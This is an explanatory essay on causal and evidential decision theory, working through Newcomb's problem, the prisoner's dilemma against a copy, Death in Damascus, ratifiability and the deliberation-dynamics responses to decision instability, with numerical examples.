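# Why causal decision theory is unstable, and the search for a general procedure that settles on good choices

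## What does causal decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. The two theories give the same answer for most everyday choices, but they can give different answers when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Philosophers call such decisions Newcomb-like problems.

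The clearest problems for CDT involve a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. In these cases, CDT's recommendation can change while the agent deliberates, and sometimes CDT recommends that the agent stop using CDT. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many replacements, but nobody has shown that any of them finds the best choice in general.

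### Two formulas for expected utility

A decision problem consists of acts the agent can perform and states the world might be in. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much it wants that outcome, and its credence in a state is its degree of belief in that state, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability.

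The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who overlooks that studying for an exam makes her more likely to pass. She reasons that she should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Suppose that passing is worth 100 to her, failing is worth 0, and studying lowers the value of either outcome by 10. Not studying is then better by 100 to 90 if she passes and by 0 to −10 if she fails. But if her chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without, studying is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40.

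So the probabilities have to take account of the act somehow, and the two theories differ over how. EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

EU_evidential(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), summing over the states s

Here P(s | a), which equals P(s and a) divided by P(a), is the agent's credence in the state s on the supposition that it learns it has done a. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) used the formula, and it gives the right answer in the student's case.

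The worry about it is that conditional probability measures evidence, and evidence can run where causation does not. Toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads: that is some reason to expect heads next time, though the first toss does nothing to the second. CDT therefore uses weights that are not conditional on the act. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the formula is:

EU_causal(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k), summing over the dependency hypotheses k

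A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The student might consider three: she passes whether or not she studies (credence 0.4), she passes only if she studies (0.5), or she fails regardless (0.1). Studying is then worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10), which is 80 again, and not studying is worth 40 again. The effect of studying on the result is now described by the hypotheses instead of the weights. The two formulas must agree as long as her choice gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

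Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis*, which Lewis received in May 1972 and which was published in 1980, proposed a forerunner of Lewis's formula. It weights each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I did this, that would happen", instead of by the conditional probability. Stalnaker gave the example of a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. On one, a gene produces both a taste for smoking and a tendency to cancer. On the other, smoking causes some cancers. Stalnaker held that the man's decision should depend on how likely it is that he would get cancer if he smoked, and that only the second explanation gives him a reason to abstain. He wrote that "only an ostrich" would count avoiding evidence of the gene as a further reason, since abstaining would change the evidence without changing whether the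 man has the gene.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl later supplied a mechanical way to do the calculation, using a causal graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how to use the graph in a decision. The agent finds the node for its act, cuts every arrow that leads into it, sets the node to the act under consideration, and works out what follows downstream. In the smoker's first explanation, the gene has an arrow to smoking and another to cancer. Cutting the arrow from the gene to smoking and setting smoking to "yes" leaves the probability of the gene unchanged, so the probability of cancer is unchanged too. In the second explanation, the arrow runs from smoking to cancer, so it is not cut. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the general rule that a correlation between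 the act and another variable remains only if the act causes that variable in the graph.

The procedure requires a graph with a single node for the act, and someone has to decide where that node goes. An accurate physical description of a machine would include transistors but no separate item called "the agent's action", so Soares and Fallenstein regard CDT as underspecified. In the standard puzzles, though, everyone agrees on the graph.

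### Newcomb's problem

The most famous of these puzzles comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

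| | Agent takes only the opaque box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecast one-boxing (million in the opaque box) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals the money received. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates the expected utility of each choice under evidential decision theory (EDT). Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box.

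To calculate each act's causal expected value, let q be the agent's credence that the million is already in the opaque box. In Pearl's terms, the agent's frame of mind yesterday is a common cause of the prediction and the act, and the intervention cuts the arrow from that cause to the act, so q is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. As Spencer and Wells point out in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the agent's credences are.

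The predictor's accuracy still enters the causal sum, but only through q, which depends on what the agent expects itself to do:

| Agent's credence that it will take one box | Credence that the million is there (q) | Causal value of one box | Causal value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The agent's beliefs about what it will choose change how much money it expects, but never which act has the higher expected payoff. An agent that knows it follows CDT is in the top row. It takes both boxes and expects about $11,000.

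Causal and evidential decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. If the predictor's accuracy is x, one-boxing has an evidential value of x × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an evidential value of x × $1,000 + (1 − x) × $1,001,000. One-boxing has the higher value when x exceeds 0.5005, a threshold Lewis (1979) derived in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*.

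### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Lewis's title refers to an older puzzle from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein give a version with these payoffs, the agent's own coming first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

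Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent. Both are deterministic and know they are identical. The copy is in another room, so nothing the agent does affects it. An agent using CDT therefore assigns the same probability p to the copy cooperating, whichever option it is evaluating. Cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p. Defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth one point more whatever p is, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1, when both could have got 2 by cooperating.

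Cooperating has an evidential value of 2, because the copy will cooperate too, while defecting has a value of 1, because the copy will also defect. Cooperating can still have the higher evidential value when the copy is imperfect. Against an opponent who will make the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating has a value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher value whenever the probability of a matching choice is above 75%.

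Soares and Fallenstein object to the assumption that p can stay fixed while the agent's own act varies. Neither act causally affects the other, but it is logically impossible for two identical deterministic programs to act differently in the same situation. CDT does not account for that constraint. Its defenders answer that the constraint is irrelevant because the agent does better by defecting, whatever the copy is doing.

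Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is the same puzzle as Newcomb's. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Each then faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner stands in for the predictor. Simulation is one way to predict somebody, and a like-minded person in the same predicament is a rough simulation. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand in both cases. He also used the equivalence against people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as fantasy, since prisoner's dilemmas are, in his words, "deplorably common in real life".

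### The dominance argument and the one-boxers' money

One-boxers reject the causal formula, so two-boxers need an argument that doesn't presuppose it. The usual one has two cases. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case, so the agent should take both boxes.

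That argument has the same form as the student's bad argument against studying, so there must be some other difference between them. Spencer and Wells use the case of an extortionist who offers, for $10, not to smash a moviegoer's windshield. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, the moviegoer would rather have kept the $10. Yet refusing to pay is plainly a mistake when a new windshield costs $1,000, because paying keeps the windshield intact. The reasoning is safe only when the agent has no causal influence over which state obtains. Philosophers call the restricted principle causal dominance. Under it, an agent who can't influence which state obtains should never choose an option that does worse than some other option in every state. The principle doesn't apply to the windshield or the exam result, because the agent can influence both. It does apply to the contents of the opaque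 box, which the agent can't influence, so the agent should take both boxes.

Most two-boxers rely on this principle, but Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers themselves, think it is false. In one of the cases that led them to this view, an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put all $100 in B if it expected the agent to take A, all $100 in A if it expected the agent to take B, and $50 in each if it expected the agent to take the envelope. Because the boxes always total $100, their causal values must also add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never permits the envelope. But an agent who takes either box will probably find it empty, and Spencer and Wells hold that the rational choice is the envelope. They adapt the example into a counterexample to causal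 dominance, and they defend two-boxing without relying on CDT, by linking rational choice to the value an option would actually have.

One-boxers have a simpler objection to two-boxing, that it leaves people poorer. With a 99% accurate predictor, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take two get $11,000. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) is named after this objection, which asks why two-boxers don't have the money if they are so smart. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a million to take, because the predictor had already reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally. He quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had developed Stalnaker's idea into a full theory in 1978. They concluded that if a good predictor pays well for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded", but that the reward doesn't make the choice rational.

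Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept that moral too, but he concluded that they don't have to. His argument considers a predictor that instead announces it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard, a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if the choice is two-boxing. If the two choices tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million and two-boxing is better by $1,000, which means they don't tie. A follower of EDT can lose out through bad luck or surprise, but can never see in advance that the predictor will enrich only those who choose irrationally as EDT defines it. One-boxers therefore never need the two-boxer's excuse and have no reason to accept it, a result Lewis called a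 standoff.

One-boxers and two-boxers seem to disagree because they make different comparisons. One-boxers compare people who take one box with people who take two, while two-boxers compare what a person gets with what that same person would have got by choosing differently with the same contents in the boxes. Both sides have their arithmetic right. Making the predictor infallible doesn't settle the disagreement, since a two-boxer can still say that a one-boxer who got $1 million would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

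According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can agree that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are in place. This position is consistent, but it means that CDT can favor becoming someone who won't follow CDT.

### Why CDT became the standard theory

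CDT was developed in response to Newcomb's problem, which is also the case most often held against it. Nozick had presented the problem as a conflict between maximizing expected utility and never choosing a dominated act, two principles that people had thought were compatible. Stalnaker's change to the formula removed the conflict, because with causal weights the dominant act in Newcomb's problem also has the highest expected utility.

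More ordinary cases helped CDT at least as much. If a gene causes both a pleasant habit and a disease, giving up the habit does nothing to prevent the disease. EDT seems to imply that people should give it up anyway, just to get good news about their genes. Some defenders of EDT deny this, since a person who already knows about her own craving learns nothing more from giving in to it. CDT also matches the reasoning used in other fields. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject the theory, call it the modern academic standard and find the same causal reasoning in the "potential outcomes" of statistics and economics, in game theory, and in the decision networks of AI textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes it as the prevailing view, though only among those who distinguish it from EDT. Many textbooks include no case where the difference between the two theories matters.

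In Newcomb's problem and the dilemma against a copy, CDT's recommendation at the moment of choice is the same whatever the agent expects to do. In other problems, CDT can be unstable in two ways. Deliberative instability means that CDT's recommendation changes as the agent becomes more confident of what it will do, as happens to a man choosing between two cities when Death has probably foreseen his choice. Reflective instability means that CDT recommends replacing itself with another decision procedure, as can happen when the agent can rewrite its own code before a predictor examines it.

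## Why can the theory's advice change while the agent is deciding?

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which adapts a much older tale. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there the next day and explains that seeing him in Damascus was a surprise because their appointment had been in Aleppo.

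Gibbard and Harper turn the tale into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. Weeks in advance, Death uses highly reliable predictions to choose a city for the man and writes it in the book. The man dies if and only if he is in that city. He knows this, and he knows that nothing he does now can change the entry.

Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the book is right 99% of the time wherever the man goes. If he is 90% confident that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. CDT uses that figure for both acts, since neither affects the book. It therefore calculates a 0.108 chance of survival if he goes to Aleppo and 0.892 if he stays in Damascus, so it recommends staying. But if he takes the advice and becomes confident that he will stay, he must conclude that the book probably names Damascus, and CDT then recommends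 Aleppo.

| Man's credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that the book names Aleppo | Chance of survival in Aleppo | Chance of survival in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent's expectations about its own choice change which act ranks higher here. Which city is better depends on what the book says, and the man's choice is evidence of what it says.

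The tie is at 0.5 because the story treats the two cities symmetrically. Suppose instead that the ride to Aleppo is unpleasant, which lowers the value of going there by 0.1. If x is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 0.89 − 0.98x and Damascus is worth 0.01 + 0.98x. These are equal when x is about 0.45. CDT recommends Aleppo below that credence and Damascus above it, so the unpleasant ride moves the point where the advice flips but leaves the advice unstable.

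### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey described what is wrong with both cities using the concept of ratifiability. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable option, meaning one that still looks best once the agent is confident of choosing it. The test separates the decision from the act. The agent supposes that it has finally decided on an option, takes into account any evidence that decision provides, and then compares carrying out the decision with doing something else.

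Jeffrey wanted the test to make evidential decision theory recommend two-boxing. Once an agent in Newcomb's problem has settled on either choice, it values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, so only two-boxing passes the test.

In Death in Damascus, neither option is ratifiable. A man who has decided on Aleppo gives himself a 0.01 chance of surviving there and a 0.99 chance in Damascus. If he has decided on Damascus, the chances are reversed. If rationality always requires choosing a ratifiable option, he can't be rational. If it requires this only when such an option exists, the requirement doesn't help him choose. Gibbard and Harper accepted the instability and attributed it to the strangeness of the case, not to a fault in CDT. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't tell the man which city to choose.

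The test can also pass too many options. If, instead of Death, a benefactor predicted which city the man would visit and left a prize there, both cities would be ratifiable, even if the prize in one were much smaller.

### Egan's counterexamples

Andy Egan thought cases with this structure showed that CDT is false. His *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, which circulated as a draft in 2005 and came out in 2007, revived interest in the subject. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he would far rather live alongside them than die. He thinks he probably isn't one, but he is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

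In Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and refraining is worth 0 either way. The agent's initial credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. It is 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0 conditional on refraining, so he starts out about 99% sure that he won't press. With his initial credence, the causal value of pressing is 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so CDT recommends pressing.

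If he decides to press and notices that he has decided, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the value of pressing drops to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10, so neither option is ratifiable.

Egan's other main case, the Murder Lesion, has no predictor. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Shooting and hitting him is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing is worth −10 because Alfred will retaliate, and not shooting is worth 0. She has trained and thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

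Egan doesn't specify exact credences. Suppose Mary's credence that a shot would hit is 0.2 given that she shoots and 0.9 given that she doesn't, and that she gives herself a 10% chance of shooting. She is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 83% confident that a shot would hit. Shooting is worth 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 10 = 6.6, so CDT recommends it. Once she is sure that she will shoot, the same calculation gives −6.

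Egan takes it as obvious that Mary should not shoot and Paul should not press. He argues that it is irrational to choose whichever of two options you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. CDT endorses such choices because it holds fixed the agent's initial view of the causal facts. He compares this to the case of a time traveler who wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria. She might be confident that, with good equipment and able accomplices, an attempt to prevent the fire would succeed. But the fire happened, so any attempt she actually makes will fail, and she should smuggle the document out instead. Egan also rejects EDT, which he thinks has fatal counterexamples of its own, and he has no third theory to offer.

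The argument relies heavily on intuition. Egan reports that some people don't share his intuition about Mary, though nearly everyone he asked agreed about Paul. Arntzenius says he has no strong intuition about the button. He thinks a causal decision theorist could reply that pressing is merely evidence of psychopathy, so the agent should ignore that evidence and press, just as he should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that anyone who still accepts CDT despite Newcomb-type cases has no new reason to abandon it here.

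That seems too quick. A two-boxer who has just decided to take both boxes is content with the decision, even if sorry about the empty box, but Paul would be unhappy with his decision whichever option he chose.

### Deliberation as a process

A natural thought is that the man in Damascus shouldn't leap from "Aleppo looks better" to certainty that he is going there. Brian Skyrms developed this thought into a theory, most fully in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). In his model, an undecided agent has a credence for each act it might perform, and these credences move as it deliberates:

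1. The agent works out the expected utility of each act from its current credences about the world.
2. It works out the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities, weighted by its credence that it will perform each act.
3. It moves some credence towards the acts that are better than the status quo.
4. It adjusts its credences about the world to match its new expectations about itself, and starts again.

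Step 3 allows many rules. Skyrms required a rule to "seek the good". According to Pacuit's summary in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, such a rule may raise the probability of an act only if the act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. Pacuit also explains that an agent would be incoherent to simply perform whichever act is ahead at the first pass if it thinks further reflection might bring information that changes its decision.

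Wolfgang Schwarz's online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics*, uses a rule of this kind called the Nash dynamics. An act's excess is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest version of the rule, an act's new probability is found by adding its excess to its old probability, then dividing the result by 1 plus the sum of all the acts' excesses.

Return to the man who is 90% confident that he will go to Aleppo, with no cost for travel. The status quo is worth 0.9 × 0.108 + 0.1 × 0.892 = 0.186. Damascus is worth 0.892, an excess of 0.706. His credence that he will stay in Damascus rises to (0.1 + 0.706) / 1.706 = 0.472, and his credence in Aleppo falls to 0.528. Two more rounds give the rest of this table:

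| | Credence in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| After one step | 0.528 | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| After two steps | 0.513 | 0.487 | 0.513 |
| After three steps | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.506 |

His credences are approaching 0.5, where the two cities have equal expected value and the rule leaves his credences unchanged. A point where this happens is called a deliberational equilibrium. In the version with the unpleasant ride, the equilibrium is 0.45. In Arntzenius's button case, it is a credence of 10/99, about 10%, that the agent will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11, so pressing has an expected value of (1/11) × (−100) + (10/11) × 10 = 0, the same as refraining.

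Larger steps can prevent this. Suppose the man multiplies each excess by ten before applying the rule. His credence in Aleppo goes from 0.9 to 0.112, then to 0.886, then to 0.115, and eventually alternates forever between roughly 0.12 and 0.88. The rule still seeks the good, since every move is towards the better city, but the moves are too large. The man who jumps straight to certainty is the extreme case, with his credence alternating between 0 and 1.

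Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains when to expect equilibrium and when to expect oscillation. If deliberation is continuous and seeks the good, the man's credence must reach equilibrium without oscillating on the way. If deliberation moves in discrete steps, his credence may oscillate, but it will still converge if the steps shrink suitably over time. With three or more options, a stable equilibrium is not guaranteed in general.

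The dependence on step size is awkward. Multiplying all of the man's utilities by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but under this rule it has the same effect as multiplying the excesses, and it turns a deliberation that settles into one that never does. So the decision problem alone doesn't determine how he will deliberate. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, study a related problem they call structural instability, in which a decision situation leaves qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined.

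An equilibrium always exists under fairly mild assumptions. Arntzenius proves this for any finite set of acts and states, provided that small changes in the agent's credences make only small changes in the updating rule's output. With two acts, a graph of the new credence in going to Aleppo against the old one shows why. The rule can't lower a credence of 0 or raise a credence of 1, so a continuous curve must meet the line where the new and old credences are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of acts. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that deliberation will reach an equilibrium. The man who takes steps ten times too large has one at 0.5, but he never reaches it unless he happens to land there.

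### What to do at equilibrium

When the man's credences settle at 0.5, he still has to choose a city. Each city is worth 0.5 to him, and so, it seems, is any way of choosing between them. Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an article on an online encyclopedia of decision theory and AI alignment, points out that CDT needs an extra rule at this point. To an agent at equilibrium, every mixture of the two cities looks as acceptable as a 50:50 one, including going to Aleppo for certain. The expected utility formula doesn't single out the mixture that matches the agent's credences. The man would also have trouble following through on a choice, because if he notices himself riding towards Aleppo and thinks again, he will turn round.

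Philosophers who accept Skyrms's picture of deliberation have drawn different conclusions about the resting point. Arntzenius argues that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", and objects that ordinary CDT breaks it, since Paul can foresee regret whichever way he decides. Arntzenius therefore proposes "deliberational decision theory", on which a rational person ends deliberation with equilibrium credences. He holds that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and that the step-by-step process only helps us see that an equilibrium exists. If there are several, the ideally rational person is in one with at least as much utility as any other.

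A drawback of this view is that decision theory stops evaluating acts. Arntzenius would like the agent to make a "mixed decision", but doubts that people have a randomizing device stored away in the brain. He tentatively identifies a mixed decision with the agent's credences. Deciding to press with probability 10/99 then means finishing deliberation with a credence of 10/99 that one will press. The theory evaluates those credences, but not the pressing or refraining that follows. Arntzenius calls this "odd, to say the least."

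In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), James Joyce reaches the same equilibrium by a different argument. As Armendt explains the view, Joyce starts from the rule that an agent must use all the freely available relevant information before it acts. The state of the agent's own deliberation is such information, and in an unstable problem the agent keeps getting more of it until it reaches equilibrium. Only then can the agent make assessments that should guide its choice. It finds the surviving options tied and may pick any of them. Joyce's 2012 and 2018 papers both allow that, when there are more than two options, some may be worse than the rest even at equilibrium, and the agent should exclude those before it picks.

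So for Joyce the final step is an ordinary tie-break between acts, not a special kind of mixed decision. He also doesn't think foreseeable regret counts against an act. In these problems every pure option leads to regret, and the expected utilities already include everything the agent cares about.

Armendt agrees with Joyce about regret, but thinks that both equilibrium requirements are unnecessary additions to CDT. He argues that CDT already gives an answer at every moment of deliberation, which is the act with the highest expected utility on the agent's credences at that moment. If the agent reaches equilibrium, the answer is a tie. If it runs out of time first, it should do what looks best at that point. Thinking takes time and effort, and no sensible theory requires an agent to go on thinking no matter how much it takes. Joyce would accept that last point, so the two views differ little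 in practice. Since working out an equilibrium in a lopsided problem can be hard, Armendt recommends that anyone who recognizes the pattern "just pick".

### Is the instability a defect?

Armendt replies to Egan by tracking how Mary's beliefs change over time. At the start, Mary thinks that a shot would hit, and CDT recommends shooting. Later she expects to shoot, concludes that she would miss, and CDT recommends refraining. CDT never recommends an act that she confidently expects, at that time, to turn out worse. Egan, on this account, uses Mary's later beliefs to criticize advice that was right for her earlier ones. Armendt also explains Egan's intuition as the result of stopping after one step of deliberation. After another step, Mary is confident that she won't shoot, so she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting looks good again.

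This works as an answer to Egan's argument, since pressing the button has the higher value only while the agent thinks the probability that he is a psychopath is below 1/11. Armendt is also right that a change of advice need not be a fault in the theory, just as a forecaster does nothing wrong by changing a forecast when new readings come in.

But CDT's advice can reverse because the agent expects to follow it, whereas a forecaster's readings don't reverse because someone believes the forecast. Dmitri Gallow, who counts instability as a problem for CDT in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, makes this point in an online exchange with Schwarz. On what he calls orthodox CDT, a man who is confident that he will go to Aleppo is not permitted to go there, and the same goes for Damascus. It follows that anyone who acts knowing what he will do violates CDT. He can comply only by acting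 before he notices what he is doing or while he is still unsure. That is a strange requirement, since the only unusual thing about him is that he knows what he will do.

The tie raises a different difficulty. At equilibrium Paul values pressing and refraining equally, so "just pick" permits either. But once he has picked, if he pressed, he expects −89 when he could have had 0 by refraining, and if he refrained, he expects 0 when he could have had 10 by pressing. Someone who thinks Paul should refrain may well be responding to the gap between a shortfall of 89 and one of 10, rather than stopping the deliberation at an arbitrary point. In the Murder Lesion, with the credences above, the shortfalls don't favour refraining, since Mary would be 6 worse off than she might have been if she shoots and 8 worse off if she doesn't. This may partly explain why Egan's informants were less sure about her.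 Armendt's version of CDT doesn't consider the size of these shortfalls, but rival theories discussed later try to build it into the choice itself.

Some ways of breaking the tie also fail. The man who dislikes the ride to Aleppo is at equilibrium when his credence that he will go there is 0.45. Suppose he knows that he settles ties by tossing a fair coin, and that Death can foresee how the coin will land. Then his credence is 0.5, at which Aleppo is worth 0.40 and Damascus 0.50, so the options are no longer tied. He can stay at equilibrium only if he doesn't know how he picks, or if his method gives Aleppo a probability of exactly 0.45. Finding that probability requires the hard calculation that "just pick" was meant to avoid.

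### How indecision turns into action

William Harper suggested in 1986 that the man should randomize. If Death can foresee that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land, the man has an even chance of survival, and the 50:50 mixture is ratifiable even though neither city is. If Death can also foresee how the coin will land, tossing it doesn't protect the man.

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this distinction undermines Arntzenius's theory, because the equilibrium calculation fails when a predictor foresees the final act. In Plommer's example, a game show host has put $100 in whichever of two opaque boxes he foresaw that the contestant would not open. Box A also carries a $10 bonus, whether or not the $100 is in it. The contestant trusts the host's foresight completely. In equilibrium, the contestant's credence in opening A is 11/20, so the probability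 that the $100 is in A is 9/20. Box A is then worth $45 + $10 = $55, the same as box B.

Under Arntzenius's theory, the mixed decision is also worth $55, the average of the two. But the contestant is sure that the box he ends up opening will not contain the $100, so he can expect only the $10 bonus from the mixture, 11/20 of the time, or $5.50. Each pure option looks $49.50 better, so the mixed decision isn't ratifiable either. Plommer shows that no other mixture does any better.

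The mistake is to average bets as if they were independent. Plommer compares it to a wager on the species of a new pet, Tim, whose brother Tom is coming from the same shelter. Cat and dog are equally likely, so betting $100 on either at even odds is fair. But suppose Tom's species decides which bet you must make. If Tom is a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. Each bet is fair on its own, but you are certain to lose because brothers are the same species.

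The same correction changes the result in the button case. At Arntzenius's equilibrium Paul has a 10/99 chance of pressing, and if he does press he is 90% likely to be a psychopath. The mixture is therefore worth (10/99) × (−89), or about −9, while refraining is worth 0. A defender might answer that if Paul left the choice to something like a die, the outcome would be no evidence about his mental health. Plommer replies that this contradicts the set-up, in which Paul takes his pressing, however it comes about, as evidence that he is a psychopath. Even where mixing works, it only postpones the regret that Arntzenius wanted to eliminate, because the contestant eventually finds himself opening one particular box and wishes it were the other. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which leads to the same credences without relying on the value of a mixed decision.

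Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), has a similar worry but is less sure how to resolve it. Schwarz treats indecision as a real state of mind that causes an act by a more or less random process, and whose own consequences may be worse than those of a firm decision. Suppose that Death predicts firm decisions correctly 60% of the time, but is never wrong about people who end up in a city out of indecision. A firm decision for either city gives the man a 40% chance of living, and indecision gives him none. Surely he should make up his mind. Yet neither city is ratifiable, and indecision isn't stable either, because both firm choices look better while he is undecided.

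Gallow responds that indecision should not count as an option. If it does, the equilibrium theorem still applies, and in the only equilibrium the agent gives no credence to "remain undecided" and splits their credence evenly between Aleppo and Damascus. But that even split *is* indecision, so the theory would both require and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but maintains that a theory that offers it as the solution must still take into account the drawbacks of being undecided.

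Schwarz doubts that one can avoid the problem by treating indecision as nothing more than credences, as Arntzenius does. Death might have a sister who kills anyone who ends deliberation unsure what he will do, which would make uncertainty fatal too. Arntzenius's proof excludes predictors whose response jumps abruptly with the agent's credences, on the ground that physical processes are continuous, but it doesn't exclude a sister whose chance of killing rises smoothly with the agent's uncertainty. Schwarz's more basic objection is that he wants decision theory to supply instructions for building an ideal agent, and instructions that end with a list of credences don't make the agent do anything.

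Schwarz has a case that shows how much we might lose by relaxing the demand for ratifiability. The man can now go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus, or go to Homs, and the god Dionysos has predicted his choice. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he waits in that city to draw the man into a mildly unpleasant orgy, worth −1. If he predicted Homs, he will release poison gas in the other two cities, which makes choosing either of them worth −25. If the man goes to Homs, he faces torture, worth −10 if Dionysos did not predict that choice and −20 if he did.

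Homs is ratifiable, because a man who has decided on it expects −20 there and −25 anywhere else. Aleppo and Damascus are not, because a man who has decided on either would rather be in the other. If Dionysos can also foresee how indecision resolves, no wavering between those two is stable. So if the man must make a ratifiable choice, he has to go to Homs and be tortured, even though he could expect to lose about 1 by choosing either of the other cities.

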